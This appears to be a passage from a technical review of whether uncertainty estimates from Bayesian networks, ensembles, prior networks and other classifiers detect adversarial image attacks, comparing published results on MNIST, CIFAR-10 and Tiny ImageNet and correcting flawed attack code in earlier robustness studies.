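Feng and colleagues used the simplest detector, which rejects images with high predictive entropy. They compared HMC, MC dropout, weight-space variational inference (Bayes by Backprop) and function-space variational inference on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for FashionMNIST.

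All three attacks targeted the average of ten sampled predictions. FGSM and 40-step PGD were designed only to cause errors. PGD+ followed the 40 PGD steps with 40 more that reduced predictive entropy, within the same perturbation budget. Feng and colleagues found that attacking accuracy first and then uncertainty was more effective than using all 80 steps to attack accuracy or attacking both at once.

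The main measure was average selective accuracy. The table also gives each network's accuracy on the FGSM images and the score random rejection would get under FGSM, which is the average of the network's accuracy on clean and attacked images. Under PGD, random rejection would score between 49% and 50% for every network.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy on FGSM images | Random rejection, FGSM | Score, FGSM | Score, PGD | Score, PGD+ |
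|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 21% | 60% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | MC dropout | 10% | 55% | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | Weight-space | 3% | 51% | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST | Function-space | 42% | 71% | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 33% | 63% | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST | MC dropout | 18% | 56% | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| FashionMNIST | Weight-space | 14% | 53% | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
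| FashionMNIST | Function-space | 24% | 58% | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 26% | 60% | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight-space | 37% | 66% | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 44% | 69% | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Every method beat random rejection under FGSM, but the scores overstate detection because FGSM often failed to fool the networks, and each failure counts as a correct prediction. This is partly why function-space inference has the highest FGSM score on MNIST, even though it achieved only about 73% of the possible improvement over random rejection. HMC and MC dropout scored lower but each achieved about 86%.

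Some of the success in detecting FGSM images was real. Feng and colleagues' plots show that uncertainty was no lower on FGSM images than on clean ones. FGSM's single step can move an image across a class boundary, but the attack takes no further steps to make the wrong prediction confident.

PGD reversed the ranking. Scores on CIFAR-10 were about 20%, close to the minimum of about 15%, so PGD+ could reduce them only slightly. It made a bigger difference on MNIST, where the score for function-space inference fell from 38.8% to 17.5%. MC dropout scored slightly higher under PGD+ than under PGD, so the extra steps didn't always strengthen the attack.

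### Why attacking accuracy also lowers uncertainty

PGD doesn't stop when the prediction changes. It keeps raising the loss, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. In a single network, the loss rises with the logit z_k of each wrong class k at the rate

∂L/∂z_k = p_k

The attack therefore pushes hardest toward the wrong class that is already most probable. If two wrong classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is six times as sensitive to the first one's logit. Repeated steps tend to widen this gap until the network assigns nearly all the probability to one wrong class. This lowers the entropy, even though the attack does not measure it.

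Sampling several models doesn't necessarily prevent this. Rawat and colleagues derived the gradient for the loss of an averaged prediction:

∇L = Σₜ p_ty ∇L_t / Σₜ p_ty

Here p_ty is the probability that sampled model t gives to the correct class, and L_t is that model's loss. A model that the attack has already fooled has a weight near zero, so the remaining steps work mainly on the models that still classify the image correctly. As the attack fools these too, the models may all agree on the wrong class, and mutual information falls along with entropy.

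Feinman and colleagues had already observed such a reversal in 2017, when they kept running BIM after the prediction changed and dropout variance rose for only 4.0% of the CIFAR-10 images. The 2021 AUROC of 0.049 for MC dropout on ImageNet follows the same pattern. The reversal also helps explain why Schweighofer and colleagues could detect PGD in 2025 by disagreement among their ten networks, since they attacked only one of them.

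### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST

Feng and colleagues conclude from their detection results that all methods fail under attack and score close to the minimum, which they put at 12.5%. That describes dropout and variational inference fairly well, at least on CIFAR-10, but not HMC on MNIST, which scored 63.2% under PGD and 60.2% under PGD+, while the other three methods scored between 25% and 39% under PGD.

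Random rejection would score about 50% here and perfect rejection about 85%. HMC's score was therefore about 38% of the way from random to perfect under PGD and about 30% under PGD+. That would make it a weak detector, but adversarial digits tended to have higher entropy than clean ones, even when the attack was designed to lower entropy.

HMC may have done better because it approximates the posterior more closely. It can sample solutions that dropout and simple variational inference miss, and an attack has to fool all the sampled solutions in the same way. The FashionMNIST results partly support this explanation. HMC again did better than the other methods, by about 16 percentage points under PGD, but its score of 47.7% was slightly worse than random, and PGD+ reduced it to 41.3%.

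The difference may have other causes. The HMC network trained on only 10,000 digits, and it was less confident even on clean ones. Its average loss on clean images was 0.20, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 82% for the correct class, while the other methods had losses of 0.02 or less. Training the other networks on the same 10,000 digits would show how much of the difference comes from HMC itself. Feng and colleagues give two figures for the HMC network's accuracy on clean images, about 96% in the description of the training and 99.26% in the results.

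The attack may not have been the strongest possible either. Each step used ten sampled models, while the final prediction used 100. Ten were enough to cut accuracy to 0.6%, so Feng and colleagues saw no need for more. But causing errors and lowering entropy are different goals, and more samples or steps might lower entropy further.

Feng and colleagues left HMC out of the CIFAR-10 test because it takes too much computation for a ResNet-18. They ran it only on a network with about 100,000 parameters and left open how larger HMC networks would behave. The positive result therefore comes from one small network and one dataset of digits.

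### Lowering uncertainty about unfamiliar images

Feng and colleagues also attacked the networks' ability to detect images from other datasets. They mixed each test set with an equal number of unfamiliar images: clothing for the MNIST networks, digits for the FashionMNIST networks and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks. Every prediction on an unfamiliar image counted as an error, so the attack only had to reduce uncertainty.

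Without an attack, the detectors scored well, between 75% and 84%. After 40 steps of PGD on the unfamiliar images, all three CIFAR-10 methods scored about 15.3%, essentially the lowest possible score. Images of house numbers that had looked unusual now gave lower entropy than almost any clean CIFAR-10 photograph. FGSM was much too weak to have this effect and left the same scores between 73% and 78%.

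HMC again resisted the attack best, but it still scored below 50%, with 47.2% for the MNIST network and 45.1% for the FashionMNIST network. Its advantage on adversarial digits therefore didn't extend to pictures of clothing when the attacker only had to reduce uncertainty.

### Errors in earlier claims of robustness

Other researchers had reported that Bayesian networks resist attacks altogether, by classifying altered images correctly. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues made this claim in 2020 in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, as did Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. In 2021 Zhang, Hua and colleagues proposed an extra training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. Feng and colleagues examined the published code for all three and found that the attacks were faulty.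 After correcting them, they measured much lower accuracy on MNIST:

| Network | Budget | Attack | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.3 | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | 0.3 | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Weight-space variational | 0.3 | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Weight-space variational | 0.3 | PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |
| Variational with extra penalty | 0.16 | FGSM | 44.2% | 24.0% |
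| Variational with extra penalty | 0.16 | PGD | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Variational with extra penalty | 0.3 | FGSM | 25.3% | 8.6% |
| Variational with extra penalty | 0.3 | PGD | 3.6% | 0.04% |

The first four rows come from Carbone and Bortolussi's code, which averaged the gradients of the sampled models' separate losses. It should have taken the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction. The difference matters because an attack can raise the average loss while barely changing the averaged prediction. Suppose two models assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to the correct class. Their average loss is 2.3. If the attack lowers the second probability to 0.0001, the average loss doubles to 4.6, but the averaged probability only falls from 0.50 to 0.495.

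These networks also had such large logits that the softmax probabilities rounded to exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient vanished for many images. A gradient-based attack then has no direction in which to change the image, so the network looks robust even if adversarial examples exist. Feng and colleagues therefore divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the unmodified network. The code also applied softmax twice, the same mistake they found in Smith and Gal's code.

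Zhang and colleagues' code attacked one randomly sampled model instead of the average. Its PGD step size was also more than 10,000 times the perturbation budget, so each step moved the pixels to the edge of the allowed range and the attack could not progress gradually. Feng and colleagues set the step size to a tenth of the budget.

They found similar errors in the code for a 2021 method of training Bayesian networks with guaranteed robustness. When tested with that code, an HMC network scored 40% accuracy on attacked FashionMNIST images, but they would expect about 6% with a correct attack. Two other 2021 studies with promising results had no public code to check.

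Bayesian networks were about as vulnerable as ordinary ones to properly conducted attacks. Under PGD, the three Bayesian networks for CIFAR-10 had accuracies between 4.2% and 5.3%, and an ordinary ResNet-18 had 4.7%. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller attack budgets and found no marked advantage for the Bayesian networks, although accuracy varied considerably with the random seed and training settings. An earlier thesis by Blaas (2021) also found no difference between HMC and an ordinary network on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

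These corrections concern classification, but the same errors can inflate detection scores. A weak attack leaves many images correctly classified or near a class boundary, where entropy is high. A detector that flags these images may miss the more confident misclassifications that a working attack would produce.

### The theory that remains

Feng and colleagues dispute Carbone and Bortolussi's experiments but accept their mathematics. The theory applies to an ideal Bayesian network in the limit of infinite data. It predicts that, for images on the surface formed by the data, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image averages to zero over the posterior. Intuitively, infinite data determines how networks sampled from the posterior behave on the surface, but not off it. The loss therefore rises in a different off-surface direction for each network, and these directions cancel over the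 whole posterior.

This result suggests that better posteriors could make attacks harder, and HMC's lead over the cruder methods is compatible with that. But real networks have limited data, and practical predictions average a finite number of samples, so the gradients will not cancel completely. Even if the gradient is zero at the clean image, there may be an adversarial example some distance away. PGD can start from a random point within the budget, which is normally off the surface, where the result doesn't apply. Feng and colleagues conclude that the theory doesn't explain the robustness reported in the faulty experiments.

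### Testing a Bayesian detector properly

To avoid these mistakes, Feng and colleagues recommend targeting the loss of the averaged prediction when attacking a Bayesian network, applying softmax only once, freezing batch normalisation and leaving dropout on. They also recommend monitoring the gradients during the attack, because gradients that shrink to zero suggest a numerical fault.

Researchers can check whether an attack works by increasing its budget, the amount it may change the image. With a large enough budget, an attacker can erase the image, so if the network stays accurate, that suggests the attack is broken. Researchers can then fix one or a few sampled sets of weights, attack the resulting ordinary network, and try the altered images on the Bayesian one. If PGD still fails, Feng and colleagues recommend AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks. They didn't need it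 because PGD broke every network they tested.

A classifier that rejects uncertain images should be tested against an adaptive attack such as PGD+. Feng and colleagues tested detection only at the standard budgets and left smaller ones for future work.

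## Do ensembles and single-pass networks do better?

On CIFAR-10, single-pass networks have mostly failed against multi-step attacks unless they were trained on adversarial images. There is more reason to expect deep ensembles to work than dropout, because separately trained networks differ more than dropout samples do. But in the main test, Schweighofer and colleagues attacked only one network in each ensemble.

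### Why separate networks might disagree

The networks in a deep ensemble reliably reach low-loss solutions in separate regions of the weight space, called basins, according to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024). Starting each network separately matters because two runs that share only the early part of training tend to reach connected solutions, and averaging their weights still gives a low loss.

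*Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that dropout samples can have weights far from those of the original network and still make similar predictions, while separately trained networks make more varied predictions. A change to an input that fools one network in an ensemble may therefore not fool the others.

This helps only if attacks transfer partially, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools some of the others. Suppose five networks each give the right class a probability of 95% in a two-class task, and an attack makes every network it fools 99% sure of the wrong class:

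| Networks fooled | Average probability of the wrong class | Ensemble's prediction | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | right | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | right | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.61 | wrong | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.80 | wrong | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.99 | wrong | 0 |

Disagreement among the five networks reveals a successful attack only when the attack fools enough of them to change the ensemble's prediction, but not all of them in the same way. If it fools only one, the ensemble still classifies the image correctly, so there is no error to detect. Mutual information is zero when all five are fooled in the same way, because they agree.

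Evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer between networks. In 2018, Malinin and Gales made static attacks on one CIFAR-10 network and tested the resulting images on networks with the same design but different random initializations. Few of the images both changed the prediction and escaped detection, even when the detector used only the entropy of an ordinary network. On MNIST, however, Rawat and colleagues fooled Bayesian networks with FGSM images made on a separate ordinary network.

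An attacker with access to the whole ensemble doesn't have to rely on transfer, because PGD can target the averaged prediction.

### Detection results for deep ensembles

Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurements, on datasets including CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet but not MNIST. In their tests, disagreement was the best signal of PGD attacks on one of ten networks.

Two other studies trained suitable ensembles but did not test whether they detect attacks. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, trained five-network ensembles on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They used the CIFAR ensembles to recognise images from other datasets, where the CIFAR-10 ensemble had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, also trained deep ensembles but left them out of the attack tests. None of the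 three studies measured how well an ensemble detects an attack on its own averaged prediction.

### Prior networks

In 2018, Malinin and Gales trained a prior network to treat CIFAR-10 images as familiar and to be uncertain about CIFAR-100 images. They also trained a second version that added FGSM images to the training data. They compared both versions with an ordinary network and MC dropout under three static attacks: FGSM, BIM and BIM with momentum. Both BIM attacks used ten steps.

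Their main measure is the joint success rate, the share of attacks that both change the prediction and escape detection. They set the detection threshold so that this rate equals the share of clean images the detector rejects. If every attack changed the prediction and the detector guessed at random, the rate would be 50%.

| Network | Extra training images | Peak joint success rate of the multi-step attacks |
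|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | over 90% |
| MC dropout | none | over 90% |
| Prior network | CIFAR-100 | 80% |
| Prior network trained on attacks | CIFAR-100 and FGSM images | 15% |

All four networks performed adequately against FGSM. Under the multi-step attacks, AUROC fell below 0.5 for every network except the one trained on FGSM images, so most of the improvement came from training on adversarial examples.

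Malinin and Gales also tried an adaptive attack that leaves the uncertainty score unchanged. If a network's probabilities are (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), the attack aims for (0.15, 0.80, 0.05), which has a different top class but the same entropy. Against a prior network, it swaps the Dirichlet parameters α instead. The attack took up to 100 steps with a budget of 40 on the 0–255 pixel scale, five times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

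The attack produced the target class nearly every time on the ordinary network, but only 45% of the time on the ordinary prior network and 40% on the prior network trained on attacks. AUROC for the prior networks fell by only about 0.10. Malinin and Gales concluded that attacks that evade detection are hard to build, and that with suitable uncertainty measures adversarial attacks "are not a great security concern". They also called for tests with stronger attacks.

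This adaptive attack was probably weak. Static attacks had already beaten the ordinary prior network and its detector up to 80% of the time, with fewer steps and a smaller budget. An attacker who knew that the detector flags only high uncertainty could have used one of those static attacks. Malinin and Gales themselves found in 2019 that swapping the α values makes a poor attack. They suggest this is because two Dirichlet distributions concentrated on different classes hardly overlap, so it is difficult to move one towards the other. Swapping the class probabilities evaded detection more often, so they used that attack in their later tests.

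### Training a prior network to recognise attacks

The 2019 method trains the network to classify an FGSM image correctly while remaining uncertain about it. The target α for the correct class is 101 for a clean image and 2 for an FGSM image, and the target for every other class is 1 in both cases. With ten classes, the mutual information is 0.03 for the clean target and 0.34 for the FGSM target, so a network that learned both perfectly would easily separate the two kinds of image.

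Malinin and Gales also changed the loss. The original loss used the KL divergence in the direction that penalises the network's Dirichlet distribution for missing any part of the target. When an image could belong to several classes, the network spread its distribution over all of them, so its output resembled its output for an unfamiliar image. Reversing the KL divergence concentrates the distribution around an even split between those classes. This distinguishes ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones and allowed Malinin and Gales to train on datasets with many classes.

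An adaptive momentum attack of up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 30 on the 0–255 scale, was tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the joint success rate reached 0.5, its maximum in this test, against ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks and MC dropout. It was 0.25 against the prior network after 1,000 steps. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Attacks made on one prior network failed entirely on others with different random starts.

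A joint success rate of 0.25 is a real improvement, especially at nearly four times the usual budget, but because of how the threshold is set, the detector also rejects a quarter of clean images. The extra work for the attacker is also modest, since a thousand steps on a single-pass network take 1,000 forward and backward passes, compared with the 400 that Feng and colleagues used for a 40-step attack on a Bayesian network.

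The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the Dirichlet output. The adversarially trained ordinary network learned to classify FGSM images correctly but was not trained to be less certain about them. A closer comparison would train an ordinary network to give flatter probabilities on attacked images. Apart from a version limited by Euclidean distance, Malinin and Gales tested only attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and they left an adaptive form of Carlini and Wagner's attack for later work.

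### Four Dirichlet-based networks under PGD

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four Dirichlet-based networks, none of which had trained on adversarial images in the main comparison:

- the 2019 prior network, with FashionMNIST or CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images
- an evidential network of the kind that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018
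- a posterior network
- a distilled network, which learns to reproduce in one pass the spread of predictions from five separately trained networks

The attacks were static FGSM and PGD, with a limit on the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 2 is slightly more than the 1.7 produced by changing every value by 8/255. On MNIST, changing every pixel by the usual 0.3 produces a distance of 8.4, about twice the largest limit Kopetzki and colleagues tried.

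They scored images by differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is, and summarised detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that come from an attack, and recall is the detection rate. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, random scores give 0.5. The worst detector ranks every clean image as more suspicious than every attacked one. Its precision at recall r is r/(1 + r), so its area is

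∫₀¹ r/(1 + r) dr = 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31

The lowest scores Kopetzki and colleagues report match this minimum. The table gives each network's accuracy under PGD and its detection scores, averaged over five training runs, at a distance of 4 for MNIST and 2 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, PGD | Detection, PGD | Detection, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Prior | 4.8% | 0.829 | 0.996 |
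| MNIST | Evidential | 40.9% | 0.598 | 0.699 |
| MNIST | Posterior | 13.0% | 0.501 | 0.899 |
| MNIST | Distilled | 0.2% | 0.863 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10 | Prior | 17.5% | 0.422 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-10 | Evidential | 1.5% | 0.445 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-10 | Posterior | 0.8% | 0.316 | 0.654 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distilled | 0.0% | 0.323 | 0.697 |

On CIFAR-10, all four networks did worse than chance at detecting PGD attacks. The posterior and distilled networks scored close to the minimum, so they were more certain about almost every attacked image than about the clean ones. The distilled network had learned from an ensemble, but an attacker still had to fool only one network, so the distilled network's failure is weak evidence about the ensemble itself.

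Kopetzki and colleagues' results don't entirely support their conclusion that none of the networks can detect PGD, whichever uncertainty measure they use. On MNIST, the prior and distilled networks detected PGD fairly well even though the attack had reduced their accuracy to below 5%. On CIFAR-10, the posterior network scored 0.763 when mutual information replaced differential entropy. That result is puzzling and should be reproduced before anyone relies on it, because the network's α₀ was usually higher on attacked images, and a higher α₀ normally lowers both measures.

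Some of the highest MNIST scores aren't evidence that a method detects adversarial examples. The prior network scored 0.971 at a distance of 0.5, but it still classified 97.4% of those images correctly, so it was mostly detecting small changes that didn't cause errors.

The CIFAR-10 results agree with the earlier finding that a prior network trained only on natural images becomes too confident under multi-step attacks. When Kopetzki and colleagues also trained their networks on PGD images, accuracy under attack improved but detection did not. This is consistent with Malinin and Gales's results, because their training explicitly required high uncertainty on attacked images.

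### Predictions from several depths

An attack on a classifier targets its final prediction, so its earlier layers may still contain evidence of the correct class. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-head Uncertainty Inference for Adversarial Attack Detection*, use this evidence by attaching extra classifiers, or heads, at nine earlier points in a network. Together with the final classifier, these give ten predictions for each image. The method treats the predictions as samples from one Dirichlet distribution and chooses its parameters, α, to match their mean and variance. Predictions that differ widely give a spread-out distribution.

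Yang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and SVHN with static FGSM only. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the maximum probability rose with the budget:

| FGSM budget | All ten heads | Last four heads | First three heads and the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.827 | 0.775 | 0.690 |
| 0.10 | 0.835 | 0.799 | 0.743 |
| 0.25 | 0.879 | 0.841 | 0.832 |
| 0.50 | 0.943 | 0.854 | 0.911 |
| 1.00 | 0.990 | 0.957 | 0.894 |

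Using all depths worked best, which supports the idea that early layers add information. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest perturbation budget is about 1.6 times the usual 8/255, and the highest scores are for images that anyone could tell apart from the originals. At small budgets, the method did about as well as the best alternative, a prior network trained with the reversed loss.

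The early heads also make many mistakes on clean images. The first classified 67.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and the ninth 93.2%, so the heads must often disagree even without an attack. The FGSM results don't show whether the method works against PGD. An adaptive attacker could also include all ten heads in the loss and push them towards the same wrong class.

### Random-set networks

A random-set network assigns belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. For example, a belief mass of 0.2 on the set {6, 8} is evidence that a digit is a 6 or an 8, but it doesn't favor either. To make a prediction, the network divides each set's mass equally among its members and picks the class with the highest total. The masses also imply a lower and an upper probability for each class, and the gap between them is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

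Manchingal tested how accurately such a network classifies images under FGSM and ten-step PGD. The attacks were static, and the main results give accuracy, not how well the uncertainty scores detect attacks. *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) describes the same tests. Accuracy under PGD was:

| Dataset | Network | No attack | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
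| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 98.9% | 55.4% | 6.6% |
| MNIST | Random-set | 99.7% | 99.1% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.1% | 23.8% | 2.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random-set | 93.5% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The last row suggests that these figures look impressive because the attack was faulty. Increasing the budget tenfold should make PGD much stronger, yet accuracy hardly changed. Manchingal attributes this to the network making many correct predictions with such certainty that the loss and its gradient are zero. If so, PGD never altered most of the images in the 60%.

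Manchingal interprets this as robustness. Feng and colleagues found the same symptom in Bayesian networks, but most of the apparent robustness disappeared when they scaled down the logits to restore the gradient. The random-set network needs a similar test, or one using adversarial images generated on another network. Without either test, the results don't show that the network resists attacks. They also don't include an AUROC for detecting attacks.

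### AEGIS on Tiny ImageNet

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) combines evidential learning with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN normally trains one network to produce images and another, the discriminator, to judge them. Here, the discriminator learns to sort images into six categories: clean images and five kinds of attack. The system also makes ten altered copies of each image, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it. It records how often the predicted class changes, how similar the internal features remain and how high the entropy is. An evidential network turns five such measurements into a category and an uncertainty score.

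The attacks were FGSM, PGD, patches that cover part of the image, geometric changes such as rotation, and "functional" changes to properties such as texture. The AUROCs on Tiny ImageNet were:

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.961 |
| PGD | 0.942 |
| Patch | 0.910 |
| Functional | 0.894 |
| Geometric | 0.883 |

These scores are high for a dataset with 200 classes, but they depend partly on a discriminator trained on the same five kinds of attack that appear in the test, so they don't show that uncertainty alone detects the attacks. By itself, the discriminator caught 89.6% of adversarial images and rejected 3.8% of clean ones. Overall accuracy was 90.7% with the discriminator and 86.2% without it.

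The evidential network's uncertainty is also about the kind of attack rather than the object in the picture. In 2026 its average entropy was 0.23 on clean images, 1.12 on FGSM images and 1.45 on PGD images. Under PGD, an object classifier can be confidently wrong while the evidential network remains uncertain, because the evidential network uses the changes in predictions and features between the altered copies.

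Boughdiri and colleagues state that they trained the evidential network only on clean images, which is hard to reconcile with the results because the network has to classify inputs into six categories. It could learn what normal measurements look like from clean images, but not how to distinguish a patch from a rotation.

The reported attacks were static. An adaptive attacker would have to fool the classifier on both the original image and its altered copies, and also make the discriminator label the image as clean. Boughdiri and colleagues list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks.

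## What do benchmarks that test several detectors side by side show?

A side-by-side benchmark runs several detectors on the same networks, images and attacks. In the broadest one, from 2021, two of the eight detectors used uncertainty. Neither had the highest average detection rate against white-box attacks on any of the four datasets, and on Tiny ImageNet one of the two caught fewer PGD images than random flagging would have. Smaller comparisons from 2020 and 2022 ranked Bayesian methods against each other, but the rankings changed with the data and the task.

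### Eight detectors on four datasets

Aldahdooh and colleagues trained one classifier for each dataset. Clean accuracy was 98.7% on MNIST, 89.1% on CIFAR-10, 95.0% on SVHN and 65% on Tiny ImageNet. All the attacks were static, but the attacker's knowledge of the classifier varied:

- A white-box attacker has the classifier's gradients. These attacks included FGSM, BIM, PGD, JSMA, versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool, which looks for a short route across the nearest class boundary.
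- A gray-box attacker knows the training data but not the network, so the attacker trains a substitute, attacks that, and hopes that the images also fool the original.
- A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. The four attacks of this kind added coloured squares, moved images along a class boundary (HopSkipJump), altered a few pixels, or rotated and shifted the picture.

Only images that fooled the classifier counted towards the detection rate. These are the eight detectors:

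| Detector | What it measures | Trained on attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout and density | softmax variance under dropout, and how close the features are to those of training images | yes, on each attack separately |
| SFAD (selective and feature-based adversarial detection) | a learned reject score, softmax confidence, and agreement with the classifier | no |
| LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) | how distances to an image's nearest neighbours grow in feature space | yes, on each attack separately |
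| DNR (deep neural rejection) | top class probability from extra classifiers that read internal features | no |
| NIC (neural-network invariant checking) | whether each layer's activations, and the change from one layer to the next, look normal | no |
| Feature squeezing | how much the prediction changes after smoothing or reducing colour depth | no |
| MagNet | how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the image | no |
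| NSS (natural scene statistics) | statistics of locally normalised pixel values | yes, on PGD only |

The first two detectors, the one from Feinman and colleagues (2017) and SFAD, use uncertainty, though neither relies on it alone. SFAD uses SelectiveNet, a method that trains a network both to classify images and to score whether to reject them. SFAD rejects an image if this score or the softmax confidence fails a threshold, or if its own prediction differs from the classifier's. Aldahdooh and colleagues designed SFAD, so they were partly testing their own work. DNR is a borderline case because it also rejects images with low confidence, but the confidence comes from separate classifiers.

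The table gives the average detection rate under white-box attacks, followed by the average false positive rate.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and density | 53.0% / 2.3% | 46.3% / 3.9% | 48.7% / 8.6% | 30.6% / 1.9% |
| SFAD | 90.0% / 10.8% | 51.7% / 10.9% | 49.8% / 11.0% | 35.5% / 16.4% |
| LID | 76.1% / 1.2% | 67.1% / 10.0% | 58.5% / 10.8% | 45.9% / 8.1% |
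| DNR | 67.2% / 10.0% | 27.2% / 10.0% | 34.5% / 10.0% | not tested |
| NIC | 99.8% / 10.1% | 78.7% / 10.1% | 85.7% / 10.0% | 100% / 10.1% |
| Feature squeezing | 94.6% / 5.3% | 43.9% / 5.1% | 35.1% / 5.1% | 28.6% / 5.3% |
| MagNet | 78.7% / 0.2% | 10.1% / 0.8% | 40.4% / 0.5% | 1.2% / 0.9% |
| NSS | 77.2% / 0% | 47.9% / 6.6% | 54.2% / 0.5% | 44.8% / 21.9% |

NIC, which uses internal features, had the highest detection rate on every dataset. LID, which also uses internal features, detected more attacks than either uncertainty detector on every dataset except MNIST. The two detectors that filter or reconstruct the image did well on MNIST but much worse on photographs. MagNet detected almost no attacks on Tiny ImageNet, where small perturbations hardly changed the reconstruction error.

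Some of these gaps are misleading because the detectors have different false positive rates. On CIFAR-10, SFAD caught 51.7% of attacks and the dropout-and-density detector caught 46.3%, but SFAD also rejected nearly three times as many clean images. At equal false positive rates, the dropout-and-density detector might catch more attacks.

On Tiny ImageNet, the dropout-and-density detector flagged no images, clean or adversarial, in seven of the 17 white-box tests. Aldahdooh and colleagues blame a poor setting for the density estimate and suspect that dropout uncertainty was lower on adversarial images than on clean ones.

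NIC's result on Tiny ImageNet is also odd. NIC caught 100% of the images from all 21 white-box and black-box attacks, which ranged from changes to a few pixels to rotations of the whole picture, yet it caught only 44% of FGSM images with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. An incidental difference in how the clean and altered images were processed might explain this, and the published results don't rule it out. NIC was also rated worst of the eight detectors, or tied for worst, on training time, storage and delay, so it was left out of the gray-box tests.

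### How the attacker's access changes the ranking

These are the average detection rates under black-box attacks, followed by those under gray-box attacks:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and density | 63.7% / 51.5% | 33.5% / 26.0% | 77.1% / 24.5% | 11.8% / 8.2% |
| SFAD | 99.1% / 93.3% | 93.0% / 65.5% | 95.1% / 56.3% | 73.9% / 66.3% |
| LID | 66.7% / 68.8% | 88.8% / 30.4% | 68.0% / 46.3% | 40.8% / 13.2% |
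| DNR | 70.2% / 65.5% | 45.5% / 29.3% | 48.7% / 38.1% | not tested |
| NIC | 99.9% / not tested | 58.2% / not tested | 79.8% / not tested | 100% / not tested |
| Feature squeezing | 94.4% / 95.1% | 47.9% / 44.5% | 75.1% / 33.4% | 27.8% / 24.9% |
| MagNet | 68.6% / 88.4% | 24.5% / 13.8% | 23.7% / 17.9% | 22.8% / 1.3% |
| NSS | 53.9% / 85.6% | 22.8% / 46.8% | 68.0% / 51.1% | 43.1% / 53.5% |

SFAD now comes first or second on every dataset. Its strong black-box results are partly due to the HopSkipJump attack, which produces images close to a class boundary, where a network is least certain. SFAD detected 96% of the attack's CIFAR-10 images.

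Under a white-box PGD attack that limits the total change across all pixels, SFAD's detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 66% to 14% as the perturbation budget tripled. Larger perturbations are normally easier to detect, but this drop fits Feng and colleagues' finding that strong attacks on accuracy also lower uncertainty.

The next table compares white-box and gray-box PGD with the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value.

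| Detector | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, gray-box | Tiny ImageNet, white-box | Tiny ImageNet, gray-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and density | 92.3% | 1.9% | 80.8% | 18.5% |
| SFAD | 29.5% | 26.5% | 7.6% | 57.9% |
| LID | 94.4% | 2.8% | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Feature squeezing | 8.2% | 46.4% | 9.7% | 30.3% |
| NSS | 57.1% | 51.4% | 58.2% | 68.7% |

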